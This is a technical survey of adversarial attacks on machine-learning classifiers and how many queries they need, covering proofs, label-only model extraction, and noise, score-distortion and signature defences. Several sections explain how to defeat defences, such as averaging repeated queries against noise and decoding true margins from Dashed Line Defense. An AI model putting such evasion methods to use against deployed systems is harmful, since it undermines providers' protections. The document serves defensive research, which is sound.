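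A query complexity of zero can mean the model is completely safe or completely exposed. If no permitted change fools the classifier, the best attack causes no errors, so an attacker can match it by doing nothing. Głuch and Urbanke give the example of two parallel line segments, one for each class, and a classifier that draws its boundary midway between them. If the attacker may move points by only a tenth of the gap, no point can reach the boundary. But the query complexity is also zero if an attack prepared in advance works on nearly every model that training could produce.

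Głuch and Urbanke acknowledge that one could measure success in absolute terms instead. A provider would find an absolute guarantee more useful, such as a guarantee that no attacker with 1,000 queries can push the error rate above 5%, except with a probability of one in a million. The proof of Theorem 1 needs almost no change to cover this, because it only counts how many classifiers each fixed attack succeeds on. It works for any definition of success, including success on a single input, as long as *p* is recalculated to match.

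### Attackers who never miss

*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, by Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, sets the attacker a much harder task. The attacker receives a list of *n* inputs and must find an adversarial example for every input that has one. A "perfect" attacker succeeds on any list and against any classifier in a given class, such as all linear classifiers. Głuch and Urbanke's attacker may miss half of the vulnerable inputs and fail completely on 1% of models. Proving that every perfect attacker needs many queries is therefore much weaker reassurance than proving a high query complexity in Głuch and Urbanke's sense.

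One of the paper's examples shows how demanding perfection is. Each classifier in the class answers "no" at every point on a plane except one hidden point, where it answers "yes". No finite number of queries can guarantee finding that point. Ashtiani and colleagues use this example to show that an outside auditor with query access can't always certify a model as robust, even if some error is allowed. The auditor fails for the same reason as the attacker, so a provider that relies on its model's weaknesses being hard to find may also be unable to prove to outsiders that the model is safe.

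Their main theorem shows that if there is a perfect attacker who needs only a fixed number of queries per input, all within the permitted distance of that input, then a learner can find a robust classifier from relatively few examples. The theorem assumes that the class contains a fully robust classifier and that a small subset of the training examples is enough to reconstruct a classifier in the class, a condition called proper compressibility.

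The number of examples is on the order of *t* log² *t*, where *t* is the VC dimension divided by the square of the error rate allowed under attack. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class is, and equals the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination. Ordinary learning needs a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension.

The proof uses the perfect attacker to test robustness. Suppose the attacker tries to fool a robust classifier on all the training examples, and the learner records every query and its answer. The list is only a few times longer than the training set, because the attacker makes a fixed number of queries per example. Any other classifier in the class that agrees with the list would give the attacker the same answers. Since the attacker never misses an adversarial example, this other classifier must also be robust on the training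 examples. This reduces robust learning to ordinary learning on the longer list.

The classifier also has to be robust on new inputs. Ashtiani and colleagues show that a small subset of the training examples, plus a few bits about which nearby queries to include, is enough to reconstruct the classifier. Because so few examples determine it, it can't simply have memorised the rest, and it will probably do well on new inputs too.

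### Does hard learning make attacks hard?

The theorem implies that if robust learning needs many examples, no such attacker exists. Ashtiani and colleagues conclude that the apparent difficulty of robust learning may not matter against attackers with few queries. This is close to Głuch and Urbanke's strategic claim, since attackers would struggle on the same tasks where developers fail to produce a robust model. But the theorem supports a much narrower conclusion.

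The result from Ashtiani and colleagues rules out only attackers who are perfect, make a fixed number of queries per input and never query outside the permitted distance. An attacker who finds 99% of the adversarial examples is not perfect, so one could still exist. They leave open whether weaker attackers would also lead to efficient robust learning.

The theorem also does not apply to the tasks that Głuch and Urbanke cite as their motivation. In those tasks, the obstacle to robustness is computation or a conflict with accuracy, not a shortage of examples, and the attacker needs no queries.

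Two papers from 2026 weaken the argument further by showing that robust learning never needs many more examples than ordinary learning. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved this for tasks where the class contains a fully robust classifier, the case that Ashtiani and colleagues' theorem covers. The method trains many classifiers robustly on random samples of the training data and classifies each input by their vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved the same result with a similar method and also obtained the best possible rate for tasks where no classifier in the class is fully robust.

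For a class with a VC dimension of 10 and a permitted error rate of 1% under attack, the new results require about 1,000 examples, ignoring constant factors. Ashtiani and colleagues' formula gives more than ten million and also assumes that a perfect attacker exists.

A majority vote among classifiers is usually not in their original class. For example, a vote among linear classifiers need not be linear. Ashtiani and colleagues' learner has to return a classifier from the class, and Montasser recalls an earlier proof that this restriction makes some classes impossible to learn robustly, even with a VC dimension of only 1. If such a class is also properly compressible, the reversed theorem still rules out a perfect attacker with few queries. But a developer who is free to use a vote could train a robust model and would not need a query limit.

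Voting has limitations. Montasser proves that, for some classes, a learner that uses robust training as a subroutine must run it a number of times exponential in the VC dimension, however much data is available. The difficulty is then computation rather than data, and it needn't hinder the attacker. Voting also can't be expected to produce a robust classifier when the class contains none, because Hanneke and Shaeiri guarantee only that the result is nearly as robust as the best classifier in the class.

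Attacks can also be hard when robust learning is easy. In the class with one hidden point, a learner needs relatively few examples to find a classifier whose hidden point is out of reach of almost all inputs. But if a provider deployed a classifier whose hidden point was within reach, no attacker could be sure of finding it. The difficulty of learning a robust model therefore doesn't reliably indicate how many queries an attack needs. Theorem 1 avoids this problem because it depends only on how well the attacker can predict the trained model's errors, but someone has to work out *p* separately for each task and learning algorithm.

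## Which kinds of model make an attacker ask many queries?

An attack can need far more queries against one classifier than against another trained for the same task. Głuch and Urbanke illustrate this with two simple learning methods on two artificial tasks, and they also prove a general theorem relating query complexity to accuracy. In each case, the number of queries depends on how much the model's answers on some inputs reveal about its errors on others.

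### Nearest neighbours and straight lines

The first task has two parallel line segments in a plane, a distance *z* apart, with one class on each. Each segment is *m* units long and has about *m* training examples scattered over it at random, so neighbouring examples are one unit apart on average. The classifier gives every point the label of the nearest training example.

This classifier's errors come from gaps between examples. A point in the middle of a long gap on the upper segment can be closer to an example on the lower segment than to any on its own, and so get the wrong label. An attacker who may move points by a tenth of *z* can also exploit slightly shorter gaps by pushing points towards the other segment. Even then, only gaps longer than about 1.79*z* are vulnerable, or about 3% of gaps if *z* is 2.

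The examples fall independently, so finding a long gap in one place doesn't help the attacker find the others. To find them all, the attacker has to search the whole length of both segments. Głuch and Urbanke prove that the number of queries needed is at least proportional to *m*. They first show that any fixed attack comes close to the best possible one with a probability that shrinks exponentially as *m* grows. They then use Theorem 1 to convert this probability into a minimum number of queries by taking its logarithm.

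The result holds only for an attacker who has to come close to the best attack, where "close" depends on *z*. An attacker who only has to do half as well as the best attack, as in the main definition of query complexity, may not need any queries. Pushing every point straight towards the other segment requires no queries and succeeds on many of the vulnerable points. The best attack also moves points diagonally into the gaps, which requires knowing where the gaps are, but this adds little. If *z* is 2 and we treat the opposite segment as fully covered with examples, the attack without queries does about 87% as well as the best one.

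In this task, *m* is also the segment length, so a larger training set makes the task larger without covering it more densely. If the segment length were fixed, more data would close the gaps and eventually leave the attacker nothing to exploit.

Suppose the provider instead separates the two classes with a straight line. The attacker picks a path from one segment to the other, queries its midpoint, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. Twenty queries locate the boundary to within a millionth of the path's length. A search along another path gives a second point, which is enough to determine the line. The attack takes about 40 queries, however large *m* is.

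A provider would be wrong to choose the nearest-neighbour classifier, even though it looks far more secure by this measure. It is hard to attack only because it makes scattered mistakes on a task that a line can solve perfectly. With enough data, a standard method that places the line as far as possible from both classes leaves no adversarial examples at this distance.

Głuch and Urbanke conjecture that nearest-neighbour classifiers behave similarly in higher dimensions. These classifiers typically need a number of examples that grows at least exponentially with the dimension, so the minimum number of queries an attacker needs would grow exponentially too. But the classifier has to store its examples, and nobody could collect or store that many in a few hundred dimensions.

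### Telling two spheres apart

The second task comes from *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018). Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. A boundary at any radius in between would separate them perfectly.

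They trained a "quadratic network", a small neural network whose hidden units square their inputs. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, a sphere stretched or squashed along its axes:

α₁*z*₁² + α₂*z*₂² + … + α₅₀₀*z*₅₀₀² = 1

Here *z*₁ to *z*₅₀₀ are a point's coordinates along the axes, and the coefficients α depend on the trained weights. The network makes no errors on the two spheres if every coefficient lies between about 0.59 and 1.

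After the network was trained on a million examples, 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside this range. Yet it made no errors on 20 million random test points, and Gilmer and colleagues estimate its error rate at about 10^−20. A random point has only a small coordinate along each axis, so the wrong coefficients average out. An attacker can prevent this by moving the point towards an axis whose coefficient is too large or too small.

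Głuch and Urbanke put the network's adversarial risk at about 1/2 for a distance of 0.18. Gilmer and colleagues report 0.18 as the average distance to the nearest error for a different network with a more conventional design. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. These distances are meaningful only if the attacker keeps each point on its own sphere. A point that moves 0.15 straight outwards from the inner sphere is halfway to the outer one, where even the ideal classifier changes its answer.

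Robust models exist for this task. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the same network on an unlimited supply of fresh examples, all 500 coefficients were correct. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that makes almost no errors, with or without an attacker, even with a modest amount of data. A provider with this task would do better to improve the training than to rely on a query limit.

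### How many queries the spheres require

The two spheres look the same from every direction, so training is equally likely to produce any rotation of a given ellipsoid. An attacker may know what shape to expect but not its orientation. Głuch and Urbanke argue that finding the orientation takes a number of queries at least proportional to the dimension *d*.

They prove this only for a simplified case in which all errors form a single round cap that covers 1% of one sphere and points in a random direction. The attacker may move points by about 2.3/√*d*, just far enough for the best attack to push half of that sphere into the cap.

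The proof uses the fact that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. If two caps are perpendicular, some points are close enough to be moved into either cap but not into their overlap. A fixed attack can move each of these points into at most one cap, so it can't be nearly perfect against both. Any fixed attack is therefore nearly perfect for only an exponentially small share of directions, and by Theorem 1 the attacker needs at least order *d* queries.

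The constants in this proof are very weak. As written, it covers only attackers who do at least 99.96% as well as the best attack. The minimum it proves grows by about one query for every 1,400 dimensions, and in 500 dimensions it guarantees nothing. Choosing different angles in the proof would improve these numbers, but a minimum of order *d* queries remains unproved for an attacker who needs only half of the best result.

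Głuch and Urbanke also give an attack on the single cap that achieves half of the best result with order *d* queries. The attacker queries random points on both spheres and averages the ones the model misclassifies to estimate the cap's direction. This works because the model misclassifies one in a hundred random points on the affected sphere. Against a network with an error rate of 10^−20, random queries would find no errors, so an attacker would have to trace the decision boundary instead.

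For more realistic errors, the minimum depends on conjectures:

| Errors | Minimum number of queries | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One cap in a random direction | Order *d* | Proved, for an attacker who nearly matches the best attack |
| *k* caps in independent random directions | Order *d* | Follows from an unproved conjecture about single caps |
| *k* caps at set angles to each other, rotated together at random | Order *d*/*k* | Follows from the same conjecture |
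| A trained quadratic network with 1% risk | Order *d* | Conjectured, on the grounds that its errors have more entropy than one cap |

An ellipsoid's axes are perpendicular, so caps at set angles probably resemble the real network most closely. They also have the weakest bound. With 325 wrong coefficients in 500 dimensions, *d*/*k* is less than two.

Głuch and Urbanke expect an attack with order *d*² queries to succeed, because about *d*² numbers are enough to describe an ellipsoid in *d* dimensions. A simple version of this attack starts at the centre and uses binary search to find how far away the label changes in a given direction. Each distance gives one linear equation for the unknown numbers. In 500 dimensions there are 125,250 unknowns, so at 20 queries per search the attacker would need about 2.5 million queries.

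Głuch and Urbanke also claim that limiting queries protects the model at a distance larger by a factor of order √*d*. They compare their own distance, of order 1/√*d*, with a maximum of order 1/*d* against an unbounded attacker. That maximum comes from their 2019 paper, *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, and relies on the assumption that letting the attacker move points by ε multiplies the size of a cap by about (1 + ε)^*d*.

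The formula greatly overstates the attacker's reach for a cap as large as 1% of the sphere. In 10,000 dimensions, it implies that an attacker can push half the sphere into the cap by moving points only 0.0004, but the required distance is about 0.023 under the geometric bound that Gilmer and colleagues use. The protected distance against an unbounded attacker is therefore also of order 1/√*d*, and limiting queries seems to increase it by a constant factor at most.

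### When accuracy protects against attack

The general theorem applies to any learning method whose errors are both rare and hard to predict. It gives a minimum of

*q* ≥ log2( η / (3*C*δ) )

queries. Here δ is an upper limit on the model's risk, and η is a lower limit on its adversarial risk. Each has to hold for at least 99% of training sets. *C* measures how predictable the errors are. For every input the attacker could reach, the share of training sets that produce a model with an error at that input must be at most *C* × δ. If *C* is 1, no reachable input has more than a δ chance of being an error.

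This protects the model because a fixed attack, which moves every input to a place chosen in advance, rarely succeeds. A newly trained model is wrong at any such place with a probability of at most *C*δ, so on average the attack makes it fail on a share of at most about *C*δ of inputs. To succeed, the attack has to reach a share of η/2. A quantity with a small average is rarely large, so the attack succeeds for at most about 2*C*δ/η of training sets. Theorem 1 then gives the minimum number of queries. Unlike the bounds for segments and spheres, this one holds even for an attacker who settles for half of the best result.

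The logarithm makes the guarantee small even for extremely accurate models. With an error rate of 10^−20, an adversarial risk of 1/2 and a *C* of 1, the theorem guarantees 64 queries. According to a figure caption in the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, a network trained on a million examples has an error rate of 10^−11, which would reduce the guarantee to 34. If a classifier gets 1% of inputs wrong and an attacker can fool it on every input, the guarantee is six queries. Each extra query requires halving the error rate, so a guarantee of 1,000 would require an error rate of about 10^−302.

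Głuch and Urbanke present their theorem as a way to avoid the conflict between accuracy and robustness that Tsipras and colleagues found, provided the attacker has few queries. But the condition on *C* excludes the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, where the same shift of the weak features fools every accurate classifier. If even one reachable input fools every model that training could produce, *C*δ is at least 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Attacks that use a substitute model work because separately trained networks make many of the same errors, so *C* is probably large for ordinary neural networks.

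Symmetry keeps *C* close to 1 as long as the attacker must stay on the spheres. Głuch and Urbanke assume that points up to 0.1 away from the spheres are also not much more likely to be errors. This seems doubtful for the quadratic network. Its boundary lies at a radius of about 1.12 in most directions, so moving a point straight out from radius 1 to 1.1 brings it very close to the boundary. The chance that such a point is an error is far higher than one in 10^20.

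### Copying the whole model

An attacker who can reconstruct a model from its answers effectively has white-box access, and can search the copy for adversarial examples without further queries. The model's query complexity is therefore at most the number of queries needed to make an accurate copy. That number is about 40 for the straight line and a few million for the ellipsoid. Researchers who study "model extraction" have been working it out for neural networks.

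Most of this work deals with networks of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. If an attacker moves through the input space in a straight line, the network's output traces a series of straight segments, with a kink wherever a unit switches on or off. The attacker can work out that unit's weights by comparing the slopes on either side of the kink.

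In *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021) proved that this approach can be made to work for every network with one hidden layer. The number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions and units, the size of the weights and the accuracy required. They suggest that lower bounds on the number of queries an attacker needs could help providers decide how many to allow each user.

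Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who sees the network's exact numerical output, and they judge the attacker's copy by its average error over random inputs. A copy that is accurate on average can still miss a narrow region where the network behaves differently. Their example is a function that is zero everywhere except for a small bump. The number of queries needed to find the bump is inversely proportional to its width, because every query that misses it returns zero.

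Extraction is also possible when the attacker sees only labels. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues described an attack that follows the model's decision boundary, which is flat except where it bends because a unit switches on or off. The attacker can work out the weights from these bends. The researchers tested the attack on an image classifier with 935,370 parameters, but they gave parts of it access to the network's internal values.

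Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) were the first to demonstrate copying trained deep networks from their output labels alone, in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. The networks they copied classify small images of digits or clothing, and have 784 inputs and four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. On 100,000 random inputs, the copies gave the same label as the originals at least 98% of the time.

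The attack needed about 5.3 billion queries for each four-layer network and 106 billion for each six-layer one. The four-layer networks have only 13,546 parameters each, so the attack used about 400,000 queries per parameter. At 1,000 queries per second, copying a four-layer network would take two months, and copying a six-layer one would take more than three years. Nearly all the queries went into finding bends in the decision boundary, and Ito and colleagues say this step most needs improvement.

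Ito and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the network's layout and can submit any real numbers as input, and that the model computes with high precision. An earlier paper by the same team, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), found that units which are almost always active can block the attack. To work out such a unit's weights directly, the attacker has to see it switch off, which becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. The paper also introduced a way to recover these weights from the next layer instead, and Ito and colleagues reuse it for other weights that their main method can't reach.

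A compact model can be hard to copy, even in principle. Suppose a network makes errors only when 100 bits of its input match a password chosen at random during training, and the attacker may set those bits freely. A single ReLU unit can detect the match. The accuracy theorem guarantees that the attacker needs at least 99 queries, since the network's error rate is 2^−100 and an attacker who knows the password can make it fail on every input. But each wrong guess rules out only one password, so the attacker needs about 10^30 queries.

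Ordinary adversarial examples are rarely this well hidden, because an attacker can usually follow the decision boundary towards them. Most attackers also don't need a complete copy of the model. SurFree, which attacks image classifiers by gradually reducing the change to one image, works with a few hundred to a thousand queries. Copying even the smallest of the networks above took millions of times as many.

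## Can added randomness make any model harder to attack by querying?

An attacker needs many queries only if the model's errors are hard to predict. Training data can make them unpredictable by chance, but a provider can also do this deliberately by making random choices that the attacker doesn't know. In 2019, Głuch and Urbanke described a way to do this for any accurate classifier, and later called it a universal defence.

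### A vote within random cells

The defence builds on randomised smoothing, which runs the original classifier on many copies of an input, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common class. A small change by an attacker then matters less because the noise is much larger.

Smoothing can also ruin a good classifier. Głuch and Urbanke give the example of two discs of radius 1, one for each class, with their centres 4 apart. The classifier answers "minus" inside the left disc and "plus" everywhere else, so it makes no errors. If the noise is strong enough to push most points out of the left disc, the smoothed classifier answers "plus" everywhere and gets half of all inputs wrong.

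The universal defence avoids this problem by taking a vote only among realistic inputs from one small region. The provider divides the input space into random cells, each smaller than the distance ε that separates the two classes. One way to do this is to cover the data with overlapping balls of a random radius, put the balls in random order, and assign each point to the first ball that contains it. To answer a query, the provider finds the input's cell, runs the original classifier on realistic inputs from that cell, and returns the majority answer, so all inputs in a cell get the same answer.

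The vote at most doubles the original classifier's error rate, so a rate of 1% rises to no more than 2%. A cell is too small to contain inputs from both classes, so all its inputs have the same correct answer. The vote can be wrong only if the original classifier gets at least half of those inputs wrong, and in the worst case the vote makes the other half wrong too. If the classes are closer than ε in some places, the bound increases by twice the share of inputs that one would have to remove to restore the gap.

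An attacker who may change an input by up to ε′ can alter the answer only by moving the input into another cell. An attacker who doesn't know the cells has to pick a direction blindly. With a suitable method of drawing the cells, the chance of crossing into another one is at most of order √d × ε′/ε, where *d* is the number of dimensions. An attacker who knows the cells can move each input straight towards the nearest boundary, and the chance that a boundary is within reach is at most of order *d* × ε′/ε. Keeping the cells secret therefore lowers the bound by a factor of √d.

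### How far the guarantee reaches

An attacker who makes *k* attempts against the same cells has at most about *k* times the chance of succeeding once. As long as the attempts fail, the answers are the ones the attacker expected, so they reveal almost nothing about where the walls are. Głuch and Urbanke later restated this result as a query complexity of at least order

ε / (√d × ε′)

For the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, *d* is 3,072 and √d is about 55. Ignoring constants, the defence protects against the following changes:

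| Attacker's queries | Largest change covered |
|---|---|
| 1 | ε/55 |
| 10 | ε/550 |
| 100 | ε/5,500 |
| No limit, and the attacker knows the cells | ε/3,072 |

The last row comes from the 2019 bound for an attacker who knows everything. This bound covers larger changes than the guarantee for 100 queries, and the query-based guarantee improves on it only below about 55 queries. SurFree needs a few hundred queries, well above that limit.

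The guarantee also covers only tiny changes. In the two-spheres task, the classes are 0.3 apart in 500 dimensions, so the guarantee for ten queries covers changes of about 0.0013. Gilmer and colleagues found that an undefended network's nearest error was on average 0.18 away, more than 100 times as far.

The 2019 theorem limits the attacker's absolute chance of causing an error. Głuch and Urbanke call their restatement a simple rephrasing of that theorem, but it uses query complexity, which compares the attacker with the best possible attack. If ε′ is very small, the best attack adds almost nothing to the model's ordinary errors, so an attacker who does nothing counts as successful and the query complexity is zero, however large the formula's value is.

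The 2019 theorem also assumes that each query is a small change to an ordinary input, but under the definition of query complexity, the attacker can query anywhere, including the empty space between the classes, where the answers are unpredictable. A binary search there could locate a wall to within ε/5,500 in 13 queries. Locating one wall is not enough to attack most inputs, but the argument about *k* attempts no longer applies once such queries are allowed. The guarantee is more convincing in its original, absolute form, with the provider redrawing the cells every *k* queries.

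The defence also needs a lot of data. The provider must have realistic inputs from every cell that matters, and even cutting each of 100 dimensions in half produces 2^100 cells. Głuch and Urbanke suggest sampling points uniformly from a cell instead, which requires no extra data. They have no proof for this version, because a classifier that is accurate on realistic inputs can behave unpredictably on others. Fewer cells are needed if the data lie on a surface with few dimensions, since the number of cells then depends on the dimension of the surface.

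The universal defence falls far short of the 2^Θ(d) queries that Głuch and Urbanke hope a future defence could force, because its guarantee weakens as the dimension d grows. There appears to be no published proof that any defence forces that many queries.

### Randomness as a secret key

*A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (Shi, Hsu and Bishop, 2019) gives an exponential guarantee against a weaker kind of attacker. Its defense makes random choices once, before training, and uses them like a cryptographic key.

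Their model combines many binary classifiers. For each one, the provider tosses a coin for every class to put it in group +1 or group −1, and trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart. One classifier might separate cats and ships from horses and frogs, while the next separates cats and frogs from horses and ships. The results of a class's coin tosses form its code. To label an image, the provider runs all the binary classifiers and finds the class whose code best matches their outputs. If even that code differs from the outputs in too many places, the model abstains.

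Suppose there are 100 binary classifiers and the model abstains at ten or more mismatches. The codes for "cat" and "ship" differ in about 50 places. To pass a cat off as a ship, an attacker has to change the answers of at least 30 classifiers, mostly ones where the two codes differ, without knowing which those are. If a change prepared in advance fails against half of such classifiers, its chance of producing the label "ship" is at most about 1%. With 200 classifiers, this bound falls to about 0.01%.

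The number of queries the proof allows also grows exponentially with the number of binary classifiers. A single classifier affects the model's answer only if the number of mismatches is right at the threshold, which is extremely rare for a query chosen without knowledge of the codes. With 100 classifiers and ten classes, the proof allows more than 100 billion queries.

However, the attacker has to choose all these queries before seeing any answers. An adaptive attacker can search for inputs at the threshold, for example by gradually altering an image until the model abstains. For such inputs, a single classifier can decide the answer, so a query can reveal something about the code. Shi and colleagues state that their proof does not cover attacks that make tens of thousands of adaptive queries. They tested one adaptive attack, which trained a substitute model over ten rounds of queries, and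 found that their model resisted it well at strict abstention thresholds.

The proof also depends on an unproved assumption that any change prepared in advance fails against a reasonable share of the random binary classifiers. Shi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 40 such classifiers. The assumption held for most pairs of classes, but many images were vulnerable to changes that made the model classify them as frogs. Shi and colleagues suspect that the networks learn to detect frogs no matter how the coin tosses group the classes.

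### Why averaging defeats fresh noise

A simpler defence is to add fresh random noise to every query. But the answers to a repeated query then vary randomly around the same average, which an attacker can estimate as precisely as the number of queries allows. Repeating a query is useless against a defence with a fixed secret, because the answer is always the same.

If the noise in one answer has a standard deviation of σ, the noise in the average of *n* independent answers has a standard deviation of σ/√n. Suppose an attacker wants to know which of two images gets the lower score, and the scores differ by 0.01. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a single comparison is little better than a guess. After 800 queries for each image, the noise in the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 0.005, so the attacker will usually pick the right image.

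The attacker in this example needs 1,600 queries instead of two, which is a real obstacle. But the number grows only with the square of the noise, so ten times the noise requires 100 times the queries. To force an exponential number of queries, the provider would have to add exponentially large noise, which would make the model useless to everyone else.

Noise is an even worse trade-off when the model gives only yes-or-no answers. If the provider reverses 10% of answers at random, each answer can still carry 0.53 bits, so the minimum number of queries in Theorem 1 less than doubles. Reversing 40% of answers raises the minimum by a factor of about 34, but ordinary users get the reversed answers too. Randomly withholding answers also reduces how much the average query reveals.

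A provider can prevent simple averaging by calculating the noise from the input, so that a repeated query gets the same answer. The attacker can respond by averaging over many slightly different inputs, or by comparing inputs that are further apart, so that their scores differ by more than the noise. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) studied noise added to the input and found that the protection depends on how large the provider's noise is compared with the random changes the attacker uses to explore. They also fine-tuned the model on noisy images, which lets the provider add more noise without losing as much accuracy.

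### Noise defences under attack

Early tests of noise were encouraging. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, tried eight leading attacks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They reported that a small amount of noise could neutralise most query-based attacks while barely reducing the model's accuracy. As they pointed out, these attacks were designed on the assumption that each answer corresponded exactly to the input sent, so an attack designed for noisy answers is a fairer test.

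Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Gap*, used such an attack, called PopSkipJump, which sees only the model's label. They allowed it 20,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10. Without a defence, the model was 95% accurate on ordinary images. With noise, the results were:

| Noise level | Accuracy on ordinary images | Images on which the attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 94% | 53% |
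| 0.05 | 82% | 71% |
| 0.07 | 65% | 60% |
| 0.05, only if the model's confidence is below 80% | 94% | 59% |

Resisting the attack on 71% of images lowers the model's accuracy by 13 percentage points. Adding more noise reduced both resistance and accuracy. As an improvement, Zimmer and colleagues propose adding noise only when the model is unsure (last row). Most ordinary images get a confident answer, but an attacker looking for the decision boundary has to query inputs near it, where confidence is low. This method resisted the attack on 59% of images, compared with 53% for weaker noise on every image at the same accuracy. They attacked only 100 images for each setting, so the six-point difference could easily be chance.

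Conventional robust training worked much better against the same attack, PopSkipJump. A model trained on adversarial examples was 91% accurate and resisted the attack on 83% of images. At that accuracy, random cropping, another way of randomising the input, resisted it on at most 43%, even with the confidence rule. A provider who can retrain the model would therefore do better to use robust training than to add randomness.

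Zimmer and colleagues allowed the PopSkipJump attack 40,000 queries on ImageNet, but it failed on 97% of images even without a defence, so those tests can't show whether noise helps.

### Misleading scores

Researchers have recently looked for ways to confuse the attacker without making the model less accurate. Many attacks use the model's class scores to track the margin, which is the original class's lead over the runner-up. They keep any change to the image that reduces this margin. A 2022 defence called Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) distorts the reported scores without changing the label, so that the reported margin often rises when the true margin falls.

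In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) showed that an attacker can largely defeat AAA by switching direction whenever the search gets stuck. Their own defence divides the range of possible margins into intervals, and each interval into narrow bands. A lower true margin produces a lower reported margin in every other band and a higher one in the rest, so the attacker can't tell from the direction of a change in the reported margin whether the attack is making progress.

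They tested the defences on 1,000 ImageNet images that the undefended model classified correctly, with 2,500 queries per image. They used a leading score-based attack in its standard form and in three adapted forms. For one of their three models, these shares of images were still classified correctly:

| Defence | No attack | Standard attack | Most effective of the four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
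| None | 100% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Random noise (level 0.02) | 95.8% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| AAA, original version | 100% | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| AAA, version meant to resist adaptation | 100% | 52.4% | 36.8% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 100% | 72.3% | 60.9% |

The original version of AAA looks like the best defence against attackers who don't adapt to it, but it is the worst against those who do. The adapted attacks barely weaken random noise, but the table doesn't include the most obvious way to counter noise, which is to repeat each query and average the answers. Averaging would greatly reduce how many images an attacker could test. With 2,500 queries, an attacker who repeats each one ten times can test only 250 images.

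Fu and colleagues also prove that the standard attack has an exponentially small chance of success against a randomised version of their defence, even with infinitely many queries. The theorem covers only an attacker who always accepts a lower reported margin and never a higher one. It also assumes that the image starts with a large margin and that each step changes the scores only slightly. These assumptions probably fail for many images, because in their experiments the standard attack beat both versions on 9% to 30% of images with 2,500 queries, depending on the model.

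The defence leaves every label unchanged, so it has no effect on attacks that use only labels. Its formulas also have a more serious weakness, which none of the four tested attacks exploits. With the settings used in the experiments, the defence turns a true margin of 2 into either 3.2 or 1.2, depending on the band. But within the interval from 0 to 6, one rule produces only values above 1.8 and the other only values below it. An attacker who knows the settings can therefore tell which rule applied and calculate the true margin from a single answer. To prevent this, the provider would have to keep secret both the length of the intervals and the point that separates the two rules, but an attacker could probably estimate both by gradually changing an image and watching how the reported margin jumps.

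## Is limiting computation a better basis than limiting queries?

Cryptography limits an attacker's computation and allows as many queries as the attacker can make within that limit. A machine-learning defence of this kind would not need a separate query limit. Researchers have built such defences for artificial tasks, but they have also found tasks where limiting computation gives no protection.

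### Inputs that carry a signature

Garg and colleagues start with any classifier that makes few ordinary errors but is vulnerable to small changes to its input, and use digital signatures to build a new task around it. A digital signature is a short string computed from a message with a private key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, but producing a valid signature for a new message is infeasible without the private key.

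In the new task, every input includes a signature on its content and the public key needed to check it. If the signature is valid, the new classifier gives the original classifier's answer. Otherwise, the classifier reports tampering, which counts as a failed attack.

To get a wrong answer, an attacker has to change the content, and the changed content needs its own valid signature. The attacker could try to replace the public key with one whose signing key they know. Garg and colleagues prevent this by storing the public key in an error-correcting code, so that replacing it takes more changes than the attacker is allowed to make. An attacker limited to polynomial time can then exploit only the errors the original classifier already makes.

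An unbounded attacker can try every possible signature until one passes the check. The signature is very short compared with the input, so replacing it counts as a small change. Suppose the original classifier gets 1% of inputs wrong, or 40% when an attacker may change five bits. With signatures, the error rate stays at about 1% against an efficient attacker, but an unbounded attacker who may change five bits and the signature can still raise it to at least 40%.

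Garg and colleagues also give a version for classifiers that must always choose a label. Each input contains many copies of a string, and the correct label is 1 if the string is a valid signature and 0 if it isn't. The classifier answers 1 if it finds at least one valid copy. An efficient attacker can neither forge a signature nor destroy all the valid copies. An unbounded attacker can replace one copy with a forged signature in every input labelled 0, which makes the classifier wrong on half of all inputs.

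The signature method also works on tasks where robust learning is computationally infeasible. On these tasks, no efficient learning algorithm can produce a model that withstands unbounded attackers, but there is a model that withstands efficient ones. Głuch and Urbanke hope to achieve the same with query limits. But a query limit would add no protection in the version with copied signatures, because an unbounded attacker can test guesses against the public key without querying the model.

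These results prove that such tasks exist, but Garg and colleagues leave open whether image classification is one of them. The underlying classifier is as fragile as before, and the signature check rejects every altered input, including a photograph that someone has only compressed. The defense also works only if the attacker has to start from an input that someone else signed. A spammer or a jailbreaker writes the whole message, and could create a new pair of keys and sign it.

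### Why computational defences need hard problems

Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. If attackers with unlimited computation succeed noticeably more often than efficient ones, there must be problems whose solutions are easy to check but infeasible to find, even in typical cases.

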